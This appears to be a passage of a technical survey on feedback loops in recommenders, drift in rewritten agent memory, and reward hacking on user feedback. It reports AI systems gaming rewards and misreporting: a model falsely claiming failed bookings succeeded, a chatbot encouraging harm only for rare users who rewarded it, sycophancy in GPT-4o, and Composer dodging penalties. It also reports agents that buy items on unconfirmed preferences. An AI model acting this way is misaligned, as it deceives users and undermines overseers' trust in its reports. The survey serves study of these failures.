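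When a system shows the same item over and over, the conditions for degeneracy are mild. Weak degeneracy requires only continuity, which is a technical condition, and some level of interest above which interest always has a chance of rising at the next step and below which it always has a chance of falling. Strong degeneracy also requires that the steps have a maximum size and that, far from the middle, the average step moves interest further out by at least some fixed amount.

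In their simulations, the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), where μ is the user's interest in the item. Suppose each click raises interest by one small step and each appearance without a click lowers it by the same amount. At an interest of 0, the chance of a click is 50%, so interest stays the same on average. At an interest of 1, the chance is 73%, so interest rises by almost half a step on average each time the item appears, which makes the next click more likely.

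A more accurate model can speed degeneration because it picks the items the user already likes most, so most showings end in a click and raise the user's interest further. A poor model often shows items the user is lukewarm about, where the rises and falls in interest largely cancel out. Jiang and colleagues also make a "surfacing assumption" that the items whose appeal grows fastest eventually become the user's favourites. If that holds, then once those items have become favourites, a perfect model that always shows the current favourites leads to degeneracy fastest.

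One simulation used 100 items and showed the user five at each of 5,000 steps. Clicking an item changed the user's interest in it by an amount that varied between items, and for some items clicks reduced interest. The system that always chose the items whose clicks raised interest most degenerated fastest, followed by one that knew the user's interests exactly, two bandit methods, and finally random choice. Under every system except random choice, the list and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the same five items.

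Exploration had mixed effects. A little random noise in the perfect model's scores sped up degeneration, because the user's first favourites were not always the items whose appeal grew fastest, and the noise helped get the faster-growing items shown. Larger amounts of noise slowed degeneration down. But with a fixed pool of items, even a purely random choice only delays it, because every item keeps being shown.

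Adding new items helps more. A system can limit how often a user sees any one item only if the pool of items grows at least in proportion to time. In runs of 10,000 steps, a bandit that tries every new item first nearly stopped degenerating when the pool grew with the square root of time. The other bandit needed the pool to grow in proportion to time. The perfect model degenerated at every growth rate tested.

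All of this depends on users' interests reinforcing themselves, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe those interests directly. The worry is more plausible for news or videos than for a help desk, where few people develop an interest in topics such as VPNs.

### Where repeated retraining ends up

Retraining may eventually settle down even if the system hasn't found the right answer. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a theory of predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

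Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise when that model is in use. The loss ℓ(Z; θ) measures the model's error on a case Z, and the performative risk is its average on the data the model itself brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

Retraining does something different. It takes the data from the current model θₜ and finds the settings that would have done best on them:

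θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. The locked-out help desk is stable in much the same sense, because it shows A, collects data about A, and ranks A first again.

Whether retraining converges depends on three quantities. ε is the furthest the data can move when the settings change by one unit. β is the most the slope of the loss can change per unit change in the data or the settings. γ is how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, which reflects how firmly the data determine the best model. If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance about a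 thousandfold.

If users react too strongly to a system's recommendations, retraining may never settle. For example, a help desk might recommend each week whichever of two phone lines was quieter the week before. If everyone follows the advice, that line becomes the busier one, and the recommendation flips every week. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example that alternates in the same way.

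Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the only stable point can be the worst model available, even when ε is small enough for retraining to converge. In their example, the model is a single number θ, the data always take the value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. This gives ε = 0.75 and γ/β = 1, so the condition for convergence holds.

The model starts at θ = 1, where the data are 0.75 and the loss is −0.25. Retraining on those data gives θ = 0.75, which would lower the loss to −0.28 if the data stayed the same. Once the new model is in use, however, the data move to 0.56 and the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14. Each later update also lowers the loss on the previous round's data but raises it in practice. The process ends at θ = 0, where the loss is higher than for any other model.

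Perdomo and colleagues also prove a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be, which is useful when users react weakly. Miller and colleagues point out that in many settings the limit is too loose to guarantee anything. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems if it also uses data from earlier rounds. The earlier data helps a system reach a stable point more often, but doesn't improve that point.

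The theory also assumes that a given model produces the same data whenever the operator deploys it, so it leaves out tastes that shift over the years. Even an optimal model is only good at prediction. For example, the bank's forecast may be accurate because the interest rate it charged helped to cause the default.

### How strong the loops are in practice

Early models predicted that web search would make popular sites ever more dominant. In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) calculated the size of this effect from how clicks fall with rank. A site with twice as many incoming links as another would get twice the traffic if people found pages only by following links, but about 3.5 times the traffic if they found pages only through search.

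Fortunato and colleagues then looked at 28,164 real sites and found that traffic grew less than proportionally with links. The models had ranked every page against the whole web, but most queries are specific and match only a small set of pages, where a little-known page can easily come first. When the researchers added realistic numbers of matching pages to their model, it reproduced the data.

This evidence is old and concerns links, not rankings that learn from clicks, but the reasoning carries over well. The only article about an obscure printer error has no rival for that query, so no loop can push it down. Loops matter where several items compete for the same question, as articles A and B do. Loops also depend on how people read the list. In the model from *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (2018), an initial lead grows only when users' bias towards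 the top ranks exceeds a threshold.

Feedback loops are difficult to measure from outside the system. *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Sinha, Gleich and Ramani, 2017) estimates a recommender's influence from a single snapshot of its users' ratings. The score was 0.11 for the music experiment with random order and 0.15 for the one with the sorted list, so it was higher where the influence was known to be stronger. It was 0.27 for Netflix and between 0.28 and 0.38 for three sets of ratings from the film site MovieLens. But the method assumes that the recommender's effects don't dominate the data, so it can't be used to show that loops are weak.

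*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes the field evidence on diversity as often conflicting. Part of the conflict may come from what researchers measure, since each person can explore more widely while total demand concentrates on fewer items. Field studies are also short, and simulations rest on assumptions that may not hold elsewhere. Movellan and colleagues' results for a retriever that learns only from its own top ten were also mixed. Operators therefore have good reason to check whether lock-out occurs, but not to assume that it always does.

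### What exploration costs

*Shuffling a Stacked Deck* argued for adding some randomness to search rankings, and the music experiments suggest why that might help. But some users get worse results so that the system can learn. If article B solves only 40% of problems, its 100 trials leave about ten more people without a working answer. If it solves 60%, discovering this means that about 1,000 more of every 10,000 later questions are solved.

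That is a worthwhile trade-off for one promising rival. But a help desk has thousands of articles, and most are useless for any given question. If 50 articles each solve 10% of the problems, testing each one 100 times would leave about 2,000 more people without help.

Stopping early saves most of this. The system can drop an article that solves at most one problem in its first ten trials, because an article as good as A would do that badly only about 1% of the time. The bandit rule with a bonus for neglected options has a similar effect, since it moves trials away from options that have been tried a fair number of times and done badly.

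Rare questions remain a problem. If staff ask something 20 times a year, giving B a 1% share means testing it about once every five years. A larger share would speed this up, but more of the few people who ask would get an untested answer, and few later users would benefit. For some questions, such as what to do about a suspected break-in, the harm from a wrong answer may outweigh the value of the evidence.

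When the assistant shows a list of links, it can keep A, the answer with the best record so far, on top and put B second. Fewer people will read B there, so evidence about it will come in more slowly, but users will still see A first.

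## How stored knowledge drifts as it is rewritten

The feedback loops described so far change which articles people see and leave the text of the articles alone. An assistant that rewrites its own notes can lose accurate knowledge without any clicks or ratings, because each new version replaces the one it came from. A stored entry can end up wrong in three ways:

- The world changes and the entry stays the same. The office gets new printers, and the note still describes the old ones.
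- The entry changes and the world stays the same. A rewrite drops the words "third floor only", and the instruction now seems to cover the whole building.
- Someone corrects one entry, but conclusions drawn from it stay in the store. A technician fixes the record of which VPN client marketing uses, while an older note still tells marketing staff to install a certificate for the wrong client.

### Four rewrites of one note

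Suppose the help-desk assistant saves a note after three support calls. Every month it shortens its notes to make room, working only from the latest version of each.

| Version | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 March: turning off Wi-Fi power saving stopped VPN drops for two of three people on client 5.2. Unconfirmed, network team looking into it. | |
| Rewrite 1 | March: turning off Wi-Fi power saving stopped VPN drops for most people on client 5.2. Network team looking into it. | Two people out of three became "most people", and "unconfirmed" is gone. |
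| Rewrite 2 | Turning off Wi-Fi power saving stops VPN drops on client 5.2 (network team). | The date is gone, and a past result became a general rule. |
| Rewrite 3 | Network team: turn off Wi-Fi power saving to stop VPN drops. | The client version is gone, and the network team appears to have given the advice. |
| Rewrite 4 | Always turn off Wi-Fi power saving for VPN problems. | The advice now covers every VPN problem and has no source. |

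*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) explains why rewriting removes qualifiers first. Designers tune memory systems for short text, speed and good retrieval, which all favor dropping words that don't carry the answer, such as hedges, sources and dates. A help desk's notes come mostly from conversation, and in earlier work that Kwon cites, 55% of entries based on hearsay in conversation lost the claim's original status, compared with 7% of entries based on business email.

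Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, followed notes through several rounds of rewriting by language models. When the model Gemma first extracted the notes, 8.4% had the wrong timing and 15.8% had the wrong degree of certainty, such as a plan recorded as a fact. By the fourth round, the figures were 69.7% and 78.1%. With another model, Qwen, both figures passed 90%. In one case, a single rewrite changed a woman who "aspires" to found a sports academy into someone who "is actively building" one. Because the settings and the mix of notes also varied between rounds, Liu and Zhao don't attribute the whole rise to rewriting.

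An experiment in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) isolates the effect of repeated summarising. Each agent in a series left its successor a 300-character note. In the test worlds with the largest losses, a fresh agent with the complete record did about as well as the agent whose experience it recorded. Summarising the complete record once lowered scores by 0.72 to 0.92 marks. When each agent wrote its note from only the previous note and its own experience, the loss grew by 1.82 marks for one model and 1.08 for another, which was 70% and 82% of their total loss.

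Facts can also disappear because of their position in the text. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) traces a line about a user's favourite skincare brand through a growing summary. The line was 40% of the way through the text in session 8 and 93% of the way through in session 30. The summary then outgrew its word limit, and the system cut off the end, including that line.

New evidence doesn't reliably correct errors in stored notes. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which an agent's notes placed it in the wrong room and described an empty pot as full. One update corrected the room but not the pot, and the notes still described the pot as full after the agent had observed it empty several more times. The researchers picked this case afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

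### Context collapse

Rewriting can also lose knowledge suddenly. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent working through AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps. After each step, a language model rewrote all of the agent's notes. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored without any notes.

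Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. They report only one case, from one method, which isn't enough to estimate how often it happens. But any system that asks a model to rewrite its whole memory runs the same risk, because nothing in the procedure forces the model to keep old entries.

### Proposals that turn into facts

A rewrite can also misattribute a statement. Suppose the assistant offers to reset an employee's password automatically after every lockout, and the employee ignores the offer and asks about a printer. If the saved note reads "prefers automatic password resets", the assistant has recorded its own suggestion as the employee's preference and may later treat it as permission.

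In *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether two personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, would record proposals as facts when the user had ignored them. They ran each agent on two language models, using generated histories of 18 sessions in which an assistant proposed a standing arrangement and the user moved on without acknowledging it. Of the ignored proposals that the agents kept, 86 to 100% were stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user. The agents dropped many proposals altogether, so the share of all ignored proposals stored this way was lower, at roughly 19 to 63% depending on the agent and the model. Turning memory on made the agents act on ignored proposals more often, by 4 to 14 percentage points.

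In a related test, an assistant suggested audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem, another memory system, then recorded that the user "prefers author-narrated audiobooks" and cited a choice the user had never made. All four models in the test later relied on that record to buy an audiobook without asking the user.

The histories were artificial, but real users often don't respond explicitly to an assistant's proposals. In a sample of public chatbot conversations, Chen and colleagues found 395 proposals by the assistant. Users ignored 24% of them and went along with another 41% without explicitly agreeing.

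Keeping the whole conversation did not solve the problem. The team paired histories in which the user accepted a proposal with histories in which the user ignored it. With the full text available, models acted correctly on both histories in a pair only 3 to 14% of the time. The team then added a check before any consequential action and a list of who had proposed each arrangement, whether the user had accepted it and where it applied. For the two models tested with full histories, these additions raised the rate from 6% to 56% for one and from 13% to 49% for the other.

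### Measuring drift by embedding distance

An operator who wants to catch such changes automatically needs a measure of drift. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose one as part of a framework called SSGM. After T updates, the drift is

δ = 1 − cos(E(M_T), E(K))

where M_T is the current memory, K a reference record of what is true, and E the embedding of each. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower the further apart they point. In practice, an unaltered log of the original observations stands in for K. In the paper's example, a user who likes mildly spicy food becomes, over several summaries, someone who "loves very spicy food", and the agent suggests ghost pepper wings.

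Lam and colleagues call the measure a proxy and report no experiments with it. An embedding mainly captures what a text is about. "Restart the server before updating" and "do not restart the server before updating" have the same topic and nearly the same words, so their embeddings can be very close. The same is true of instructions to wait 15 minutes and to wait 50 minutes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the negated instruction has a similarity of 0.95 to the original and a faithful paraphrase has 0.85. The drift is then 0.05 for the dangerous change and 0.15 for the harmless one, so any threshold low enough to flag the negation also flags the paraphrase. Choi and colleagues cite research showing that similarity measures based on embeddings can overlook contradictions.

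Embedding a whole memory at once makes this worse, because altering one line in a thousand barely changes the result. The measure also misses changes in the world if the log is equally out of date.

### Answers that rest on outdated facts

Entries often go out of date without anyone contradicting them. For example, an employee listed at the London office might mention a new parking permit in Leeds, then ask a week later how to print a poster. The STALE benchmark contains 400 cases of this kind. Sun and He (2026) report in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* that a prototype by the benchmark's designers identified the user's current situation 91% of the time but adapted its open-ended advice only 32% of the time. In about two thirds of the failures to adapt, the newer evidence was in the model's input.

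Checking an answer for false statements often misses an outdated assumption, because the answer can rely on the assumption without stating it. Directions to a London printer, for example, assume that the employee still works in London but need not say so. When Sun and He had a strong model check draft answers in this way, it found the outdated assumption in 88% of cases where the question was directly about the changed fact, in all cases where the question took the old fact for granted, and in only 38% of cases where the request was open-ended.

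The StateAuditor system also checks from the store to the answer. It lists what has changed about the user and tests whether the draft answer fits each current value. For each change, a language model must quote an older and a newer entry, and ordinary code confirms that both quotations match the store and that the dates are in the right order. If the draft depends on the old value, a model rewrites the draft.

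With 50 sessions of history per case, StateAuditor answered 73.6% of questions correctly, compared with 68.6% for its predecessor and 39.5% for retrieval alone. A control that used the same evidence and number of model calls but didn't search for old-to-new changes scored 69.2%, so most of the gain over the predecessor came from that search. Another variant scored 87.9%, but it saw all three test questions about a case together, so Sun and He treat that figure only as an upper bound.

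The code verifies quotations and dates, but it cannot check whether the newer entry replaces the older one. In one test, it accepted all 290 planted pairs in which the newer entry did not replace the older one. On a harder set of 120 cases, the system did not improve accuracy. It also rewrote 80% of answers where nothing had changed, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that only repairs outdated answers rewrote 3% of these unchanged cases and still scored 72.3%.

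### Corrections that leave old conclusions behind

Correcting a fact does nothing to the notes that the assistant has already derived from it. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, gave an assistant 24 facts, six of them false, and had it save conclusions as it went. After the team corrected a false fact but left the outdated conclusion in place, the assistant answered 90.7% of the test questions correctly. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. (An agent can also recreate an error by acting on it again, which a later section covers.)

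Many memory systems don't update a stored fact when something it depends on changes. *MEME* (2026) tested six of them on conversations in which, for example, a user says which medicine they would switch to if their health condition changed, and later reports the change. When asked for the new value, such as the current medicine, the systems were right 3% of the time on average. When no rule supplied a new value and the right answer was "uncertain", they were right 2% of the time. Searching the unedited conversations worked no better. Most systems had stored both the rule and the change, but either the search failed to retrieve the change or the model failed to use it. All six ran on a small model, gpt-4.1-mini. Using the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 in one of them prevented some of the errors, at about 23 times the cost.

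Entries that a change has made invalid are also harder to find when they are further from the change. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) scores systems on finding these entries and penalizes both misses and false alarms. The memory system Zep scored 67 out of 100 for entries one step from the change and 35 for entries three or more steps away.

A system can repair its conclusions when facts change if it records which facts they rest on, though it may not need to record all of them. Suppose the help desk sends a laptop to a senior technician if the laptop holds payroll data or belongs to a director, and one laptop meets both conditions. If its owner turns out not to be a director, it should still go to a senior technician because it holds payroll data. The system can record only the payroll data as the reason and reconsider only if that fact changes. Chae and colleagues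 use the term "certificate" for a set of facts that is enough to support a conclusion.

In one test, a language model linked each conclusion only to the facts that materially supported it. In the longest chains of reasoning, following these links from a corrected fact reached about half of the conclusions derived from it, but 95 to 100% of those that were actually wrong. The same number of randomly chosen links reached about two thirds. Selective linking also meant redoing 44 to 57% fewer conclusions than a complete record would require, with accuracy close to that of the complete record. These savings depend on some facts being redundant. In look-up chains where every fact is essential, the system has to record nearly all the links. To redo a conclusion, it also still needs all the relevant facts, including those it had not linked.

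### What the remedies cost

Keeping the original record lets a system rebuild a note from its source. Lam and colleagues prove that if each rewrite adds at most ε of drift, then T rewrites add at most Tε, while rebuilding every N rewrites limits the total to about Nε plus any error left by the rebuilding. With ε at 0.01, rebuilding every ten rewrites lowers the limit after 100 rewrites from 1 to about 0.1 plus that error. The proof assumes that rebuilding works, which is the hard part in practice. Some systems also make rebuilding impossible. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) notes that Mem0 destroys the evidence by overwriting or deleting entries when they conflict.

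A raw record grows with every conversation and can't fully replace rewriting. In *Can an LLM dream?* (2026), an agent with a text memory ended with 14% recall when it never rewrote that memory and 76% when it did. But rewriting can also make evidence harder to find. *Memory Tax* (2026) shows cases where a rewritten entry ranked lower in a search than the original text would have, because the rewrite had split the evidence, buried it in other material or phrased it differently from the question. Searching both notes and originals covers more wordings, but duplicates and superseded versions then take up some of the few places in the model's input.

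Small edits leave the rest of the stored text unchanged. Zhang and colleagues store notes as separate numbered items. A language model proposes additions, and ordinary code merges them into the list. Their method beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and cut adaptation time by 86.9%. Because the list keeps growing, the system removes duplicates by comparing embeddings. This comparison has the same weakness as the drift measure, since "turn off power saving" and "do not turn off power saving" can look like near-duplicates.

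Dates and sources survive better in labelled fields. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the status in brackets and one with separate lines for source, certainty and date. Two models then had to compress eight notes into 25 or 12 words in total. With one model, the claim's status survived 30% of the time in the labelled form and 14% in the bracketed form. With the other, it survived 56% and 41% of the time. Making the bracketed text longer didn't help. Labels add little overhead, but they still fail often at this level of compression. A date also doesn't show when a fact expires. SSGM would archive entries that have gone too long without a successful retrieval, but a note about a rare fault can go unused for two years and still be right.

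Checking entries before saving them does not reliably keep out errors. In Liu and Zhao's tests, models approved 59 to 89% of entries that the history did not support. Stricter checking can also reject valid entries. When Gemma had to confirm four additional true details about each valid entry, its approval rate for those entries fell from 93.3% to 2.6%. Lam and colleagues point out that a filter that rejects contradictions may also block genuine updates, such as a change of address. Protecting entries against unwarranted changes thus makes it harder to keep them up to date.

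Missing and distorted entries cause different failures. In *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026), a model with an empty memory always declined to answer, while one with a lossy memory repeated the wrong value in up to 39% of trials. Memories worked better when they kept the governing rule and left out conclusions the model could work out again. As the space limit tightened, the share of trials in which a correction was possible fell from 46% to zero with ordinary summaries. With memories that put the rule first, it stayed between 56% and 82%, and those memories took up less space. For the help desk, this would mean storing the network team's current policy and working out what it implies for each caller's laptop when the question comes in, which requires some extra computation each time.

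## When a system learns to win approval instead of being useful

Position bias and self-selected ratings distort a usage signal even if nobody acts on it. Reward hacking also requires an optimiser, which keeps searching for whatever scores highest and so tends to find the places where the signal is most wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the difference between value and signal as a proxy gap:

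Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

Here x is a request, y is the system's output, r* is what the developers want and r̃ is the reward they can measure. Reward hacking means moving toward outputs that raise r̃ but lower r*.

Suppose 200 help-desk articles match questions about printing. For 198 of them, the share of people who click equals the share the article would help, and it never exceeds 60%. The other two have titles like "Fix any printer in ten seconds". Of the people who see those titles, 70% click, but the articles help only 10%. Averaged over all 200 articles, the click rate overstates usefulness by only 0.6 percentage points, yet a ranker that sorts by click rate puts those two articles first and second. Correcting for position doesn't fix this, because people did see the titles and want to click.

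A high rating doesn't always mean an answer was useful. An employee who blames the network team for a slow laptop may give a thumbs-up to an answer that cites a page blaming the network. A ranker trained on many such ratings can learn to rank sources higher when they match the user's opinion.

The problem tends to get worse as optimisation gets stronger. Wang and colleagues explain that early in training, a high reward usually goes with real quality. Later, the optimiser reaches outputs that resemble little in the data the reward is based on, and these can score highly for superficial reasons.

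### What engagement rankings select

The largest direct tests come from social media feeds, which rank posts without a query. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which Facebook removed some quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. The most important of these terms were those against clickbait and "ad farms". After a month these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) argues that clicks can also mislead because they often record uncertainty or even dissatisfaction.

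Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged both sets, mixed together in random order. (The study randomised the order of the tweets, and did not assign people to different feeds.)

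The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Users wanted to see the ranked tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but they wanted to see the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones (by 0.18). For politics, the ranking therefore favoured tweets that users would react to over tweets they wanted to see.

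Ranking by what people say they want had a different fault. When Milli and colleagues reordered each user's tweets by stated preference, anger and partisanship fell. But partisanship fell almost entirely because users saw fewer tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A ranker that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could pick up the same tendency to favour agreeable sources. The test had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and a larger pool might have included civil disagreement that people were happy to read.

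The choice of signal also matters. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in posts. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30, but the values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. Users mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but their replies followed this pattern much less, probably because people also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post brings more posts like it, though they have not tested whether one causes the other.

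*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 participants to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, with no significant effect on wellbeing. It also led some of them to follow conservative activists. People kept following such accounts after the ranking was turned off, so an operator who undoes an update may not undo its effect on users.

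None of these audits can show that engagement alone caused the effects it found, since a platform's ranking may contain hundreds of other terms. They also provide little evidence about a person who types a specific question and can tell whether the answer worked.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

The best-measured cases of reward hacking are in language models whose weights change in response to feedback. These models write their own outputs, so they have far more ways to win approval than a ranker does.

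*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. In each round, the researchers trained the model toward the highest-rated replies and away from the lowest-rated, then collected new conversations with the updated model.

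In one setting, users wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to rate the model badly when it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip. A help-desk assistant could have the same incentive if a password reset fails in the background and the employee rates the conversation before trying to log in.

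In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence, and only some of them rewarded the chatbot for encouraging it. Even when these users were just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour would barely change an average taken over all users.

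The mitigations had mixed results. Adding standard safety data to the training improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, this stopped the model from lying, but it learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Benchmarks for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity often showed no change after training on bad feedback. When only 2% of users gave such feedback, the scores were the same as before training.

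The simulated users rated as the researchers instructed, so the experiments can't show how common such ratings are among real people. But they show that an optimiser can exploit a rare flaw in feedback if it can identify the users whose feedback has that flaw.

### Hearts and thumbs at Meta

Meta has tested this kind of training on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained the chatbot on combined rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts.

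| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rates of hearts come from a live test with about a million prompts per version. The 28% rise is small in absolute terms, from 1 to 1.28 hearts per thousand replies.

The chatbot learned to say "bye" because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. In the most extreme cases, the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. At a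 help desk, a similar reward would count against an assistant that declines to reset a password for a caller who can't prove who they are.

A second Meta team worked on chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, trained models to predict thumbs and other reactions, and found that scores from the thumbs-up model broadly agreed with those from a reward model based on trained annotators' judgements. They still concluded that such models were unsuitable for direct optimisation, because of four biases:

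- Users often skip the thumbs-up on a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so the model prefers a long answer to a useful question.
- Thumbs-ups cluster at the end of a conversation, where people and chatbots exchange pleasantries, which rewards flattery.
- The balance of positive and negative ratings differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict a rating from the type of conversation without judging the reply.
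- A user who was already happy may rate the next reply well whatever it contains.

Careful human judgements don't remove the danger either. The main reward in this project came from annotators' preferences, yet the twelfth version over-optimised it. The reward model scored that version's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, a measure of active users' engagement fell by 2.9%.

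### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

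The tests before release mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. It completed the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

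The test with users was a poor check on the ratings because it measured much the same thing. An update that makes a model more pleasing will do well in a trial that measures whether people are pleased, so this test left the update unverified in the sense used here.

### Retraining on live use at Cursor

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, goes further and retrains its coding model Composer as people use it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor can release a new version every five hours. Cursor bases the training rewards on users' responses and screens each version for serious regressions with a set of tests.

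Composer's team reports two ways the model exploited its reward. The system originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the bad reward. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The team noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

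Neither Meta's thumbs ratings nor Cursor's reward for Composer measured whether a question was worth asking. The ratings pushed models to ask fewer questions, while the reward pushed Composer to ask more.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use than in simulation, because real users have work to finish and will notice exploits, which makes each one a kind of bug report. This is convincing for failures that annoy people, but much less so for flattery or false reports of success, which users may reward for some time before they discover the problem, if they ever do.

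### What the same feedback improved

User feedback also brought measured gains in these systems. In a live comparison, Cursor's retraining made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in users' code and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. Seven of Meta's eight publicly released character models increased engagement, and one raised the number of people who engaged by 8.8%. In feeds, Cunningham and colleagues find strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. The share of views going to untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, though the normal rankings also included measures of quality.

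Cursor's result is the best evidence of usefulness, because programmers have a reason to delete code that doesn't work. The gain in hearts at Meta is much weaker evidence, because hearts were the training target and helpfulness fell. Engagement was the purpose of the character chatbots, so a rise in engagement counts as success for Meta but does not show that users were better off.

### What carries over to a retriever

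A retriever can only promote what is already in the store, so it has fewer ways than a language model to win approval without being useful. It can't invent a booking, for example, or add a goodbye to an article. The damage it can do depends on whether the store holds items that users like but that don't help them.

The signal's flaws remain however the system uses it. If employees give a thumbs-up when a conversation ends, an article on how to close a ticket will get credit for repairs it didn't help with. An article that helps diagnose a problem will get less credit than the one with the final fix, even if nobody could have found the fix without it. The system can also credit an article for a rating that the language model's tone earned. In a close parallel to Cursor's first exploit, if the help desk discards searches that time out, a bandit choosing between search strategies gets no penalty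 for picking one that stalls on hard questions.

Such an error can also spread well beyond the articles that people rated. A re-ranker trained on thumbs could learn that reassuring language wins, and apply this to every article in the store. If it also receives information about the user, it could in principle learn to show agreeable sources only to the people who reward them, as in the 2% experiment. These are inferences from how the signals and optimisers behave, and the size of the effect in retrieval is still unknown. (An agent can pick up similar habits with no change in weights, by saving and reusing the answers that users liked, and hostile raters add a further problem.)

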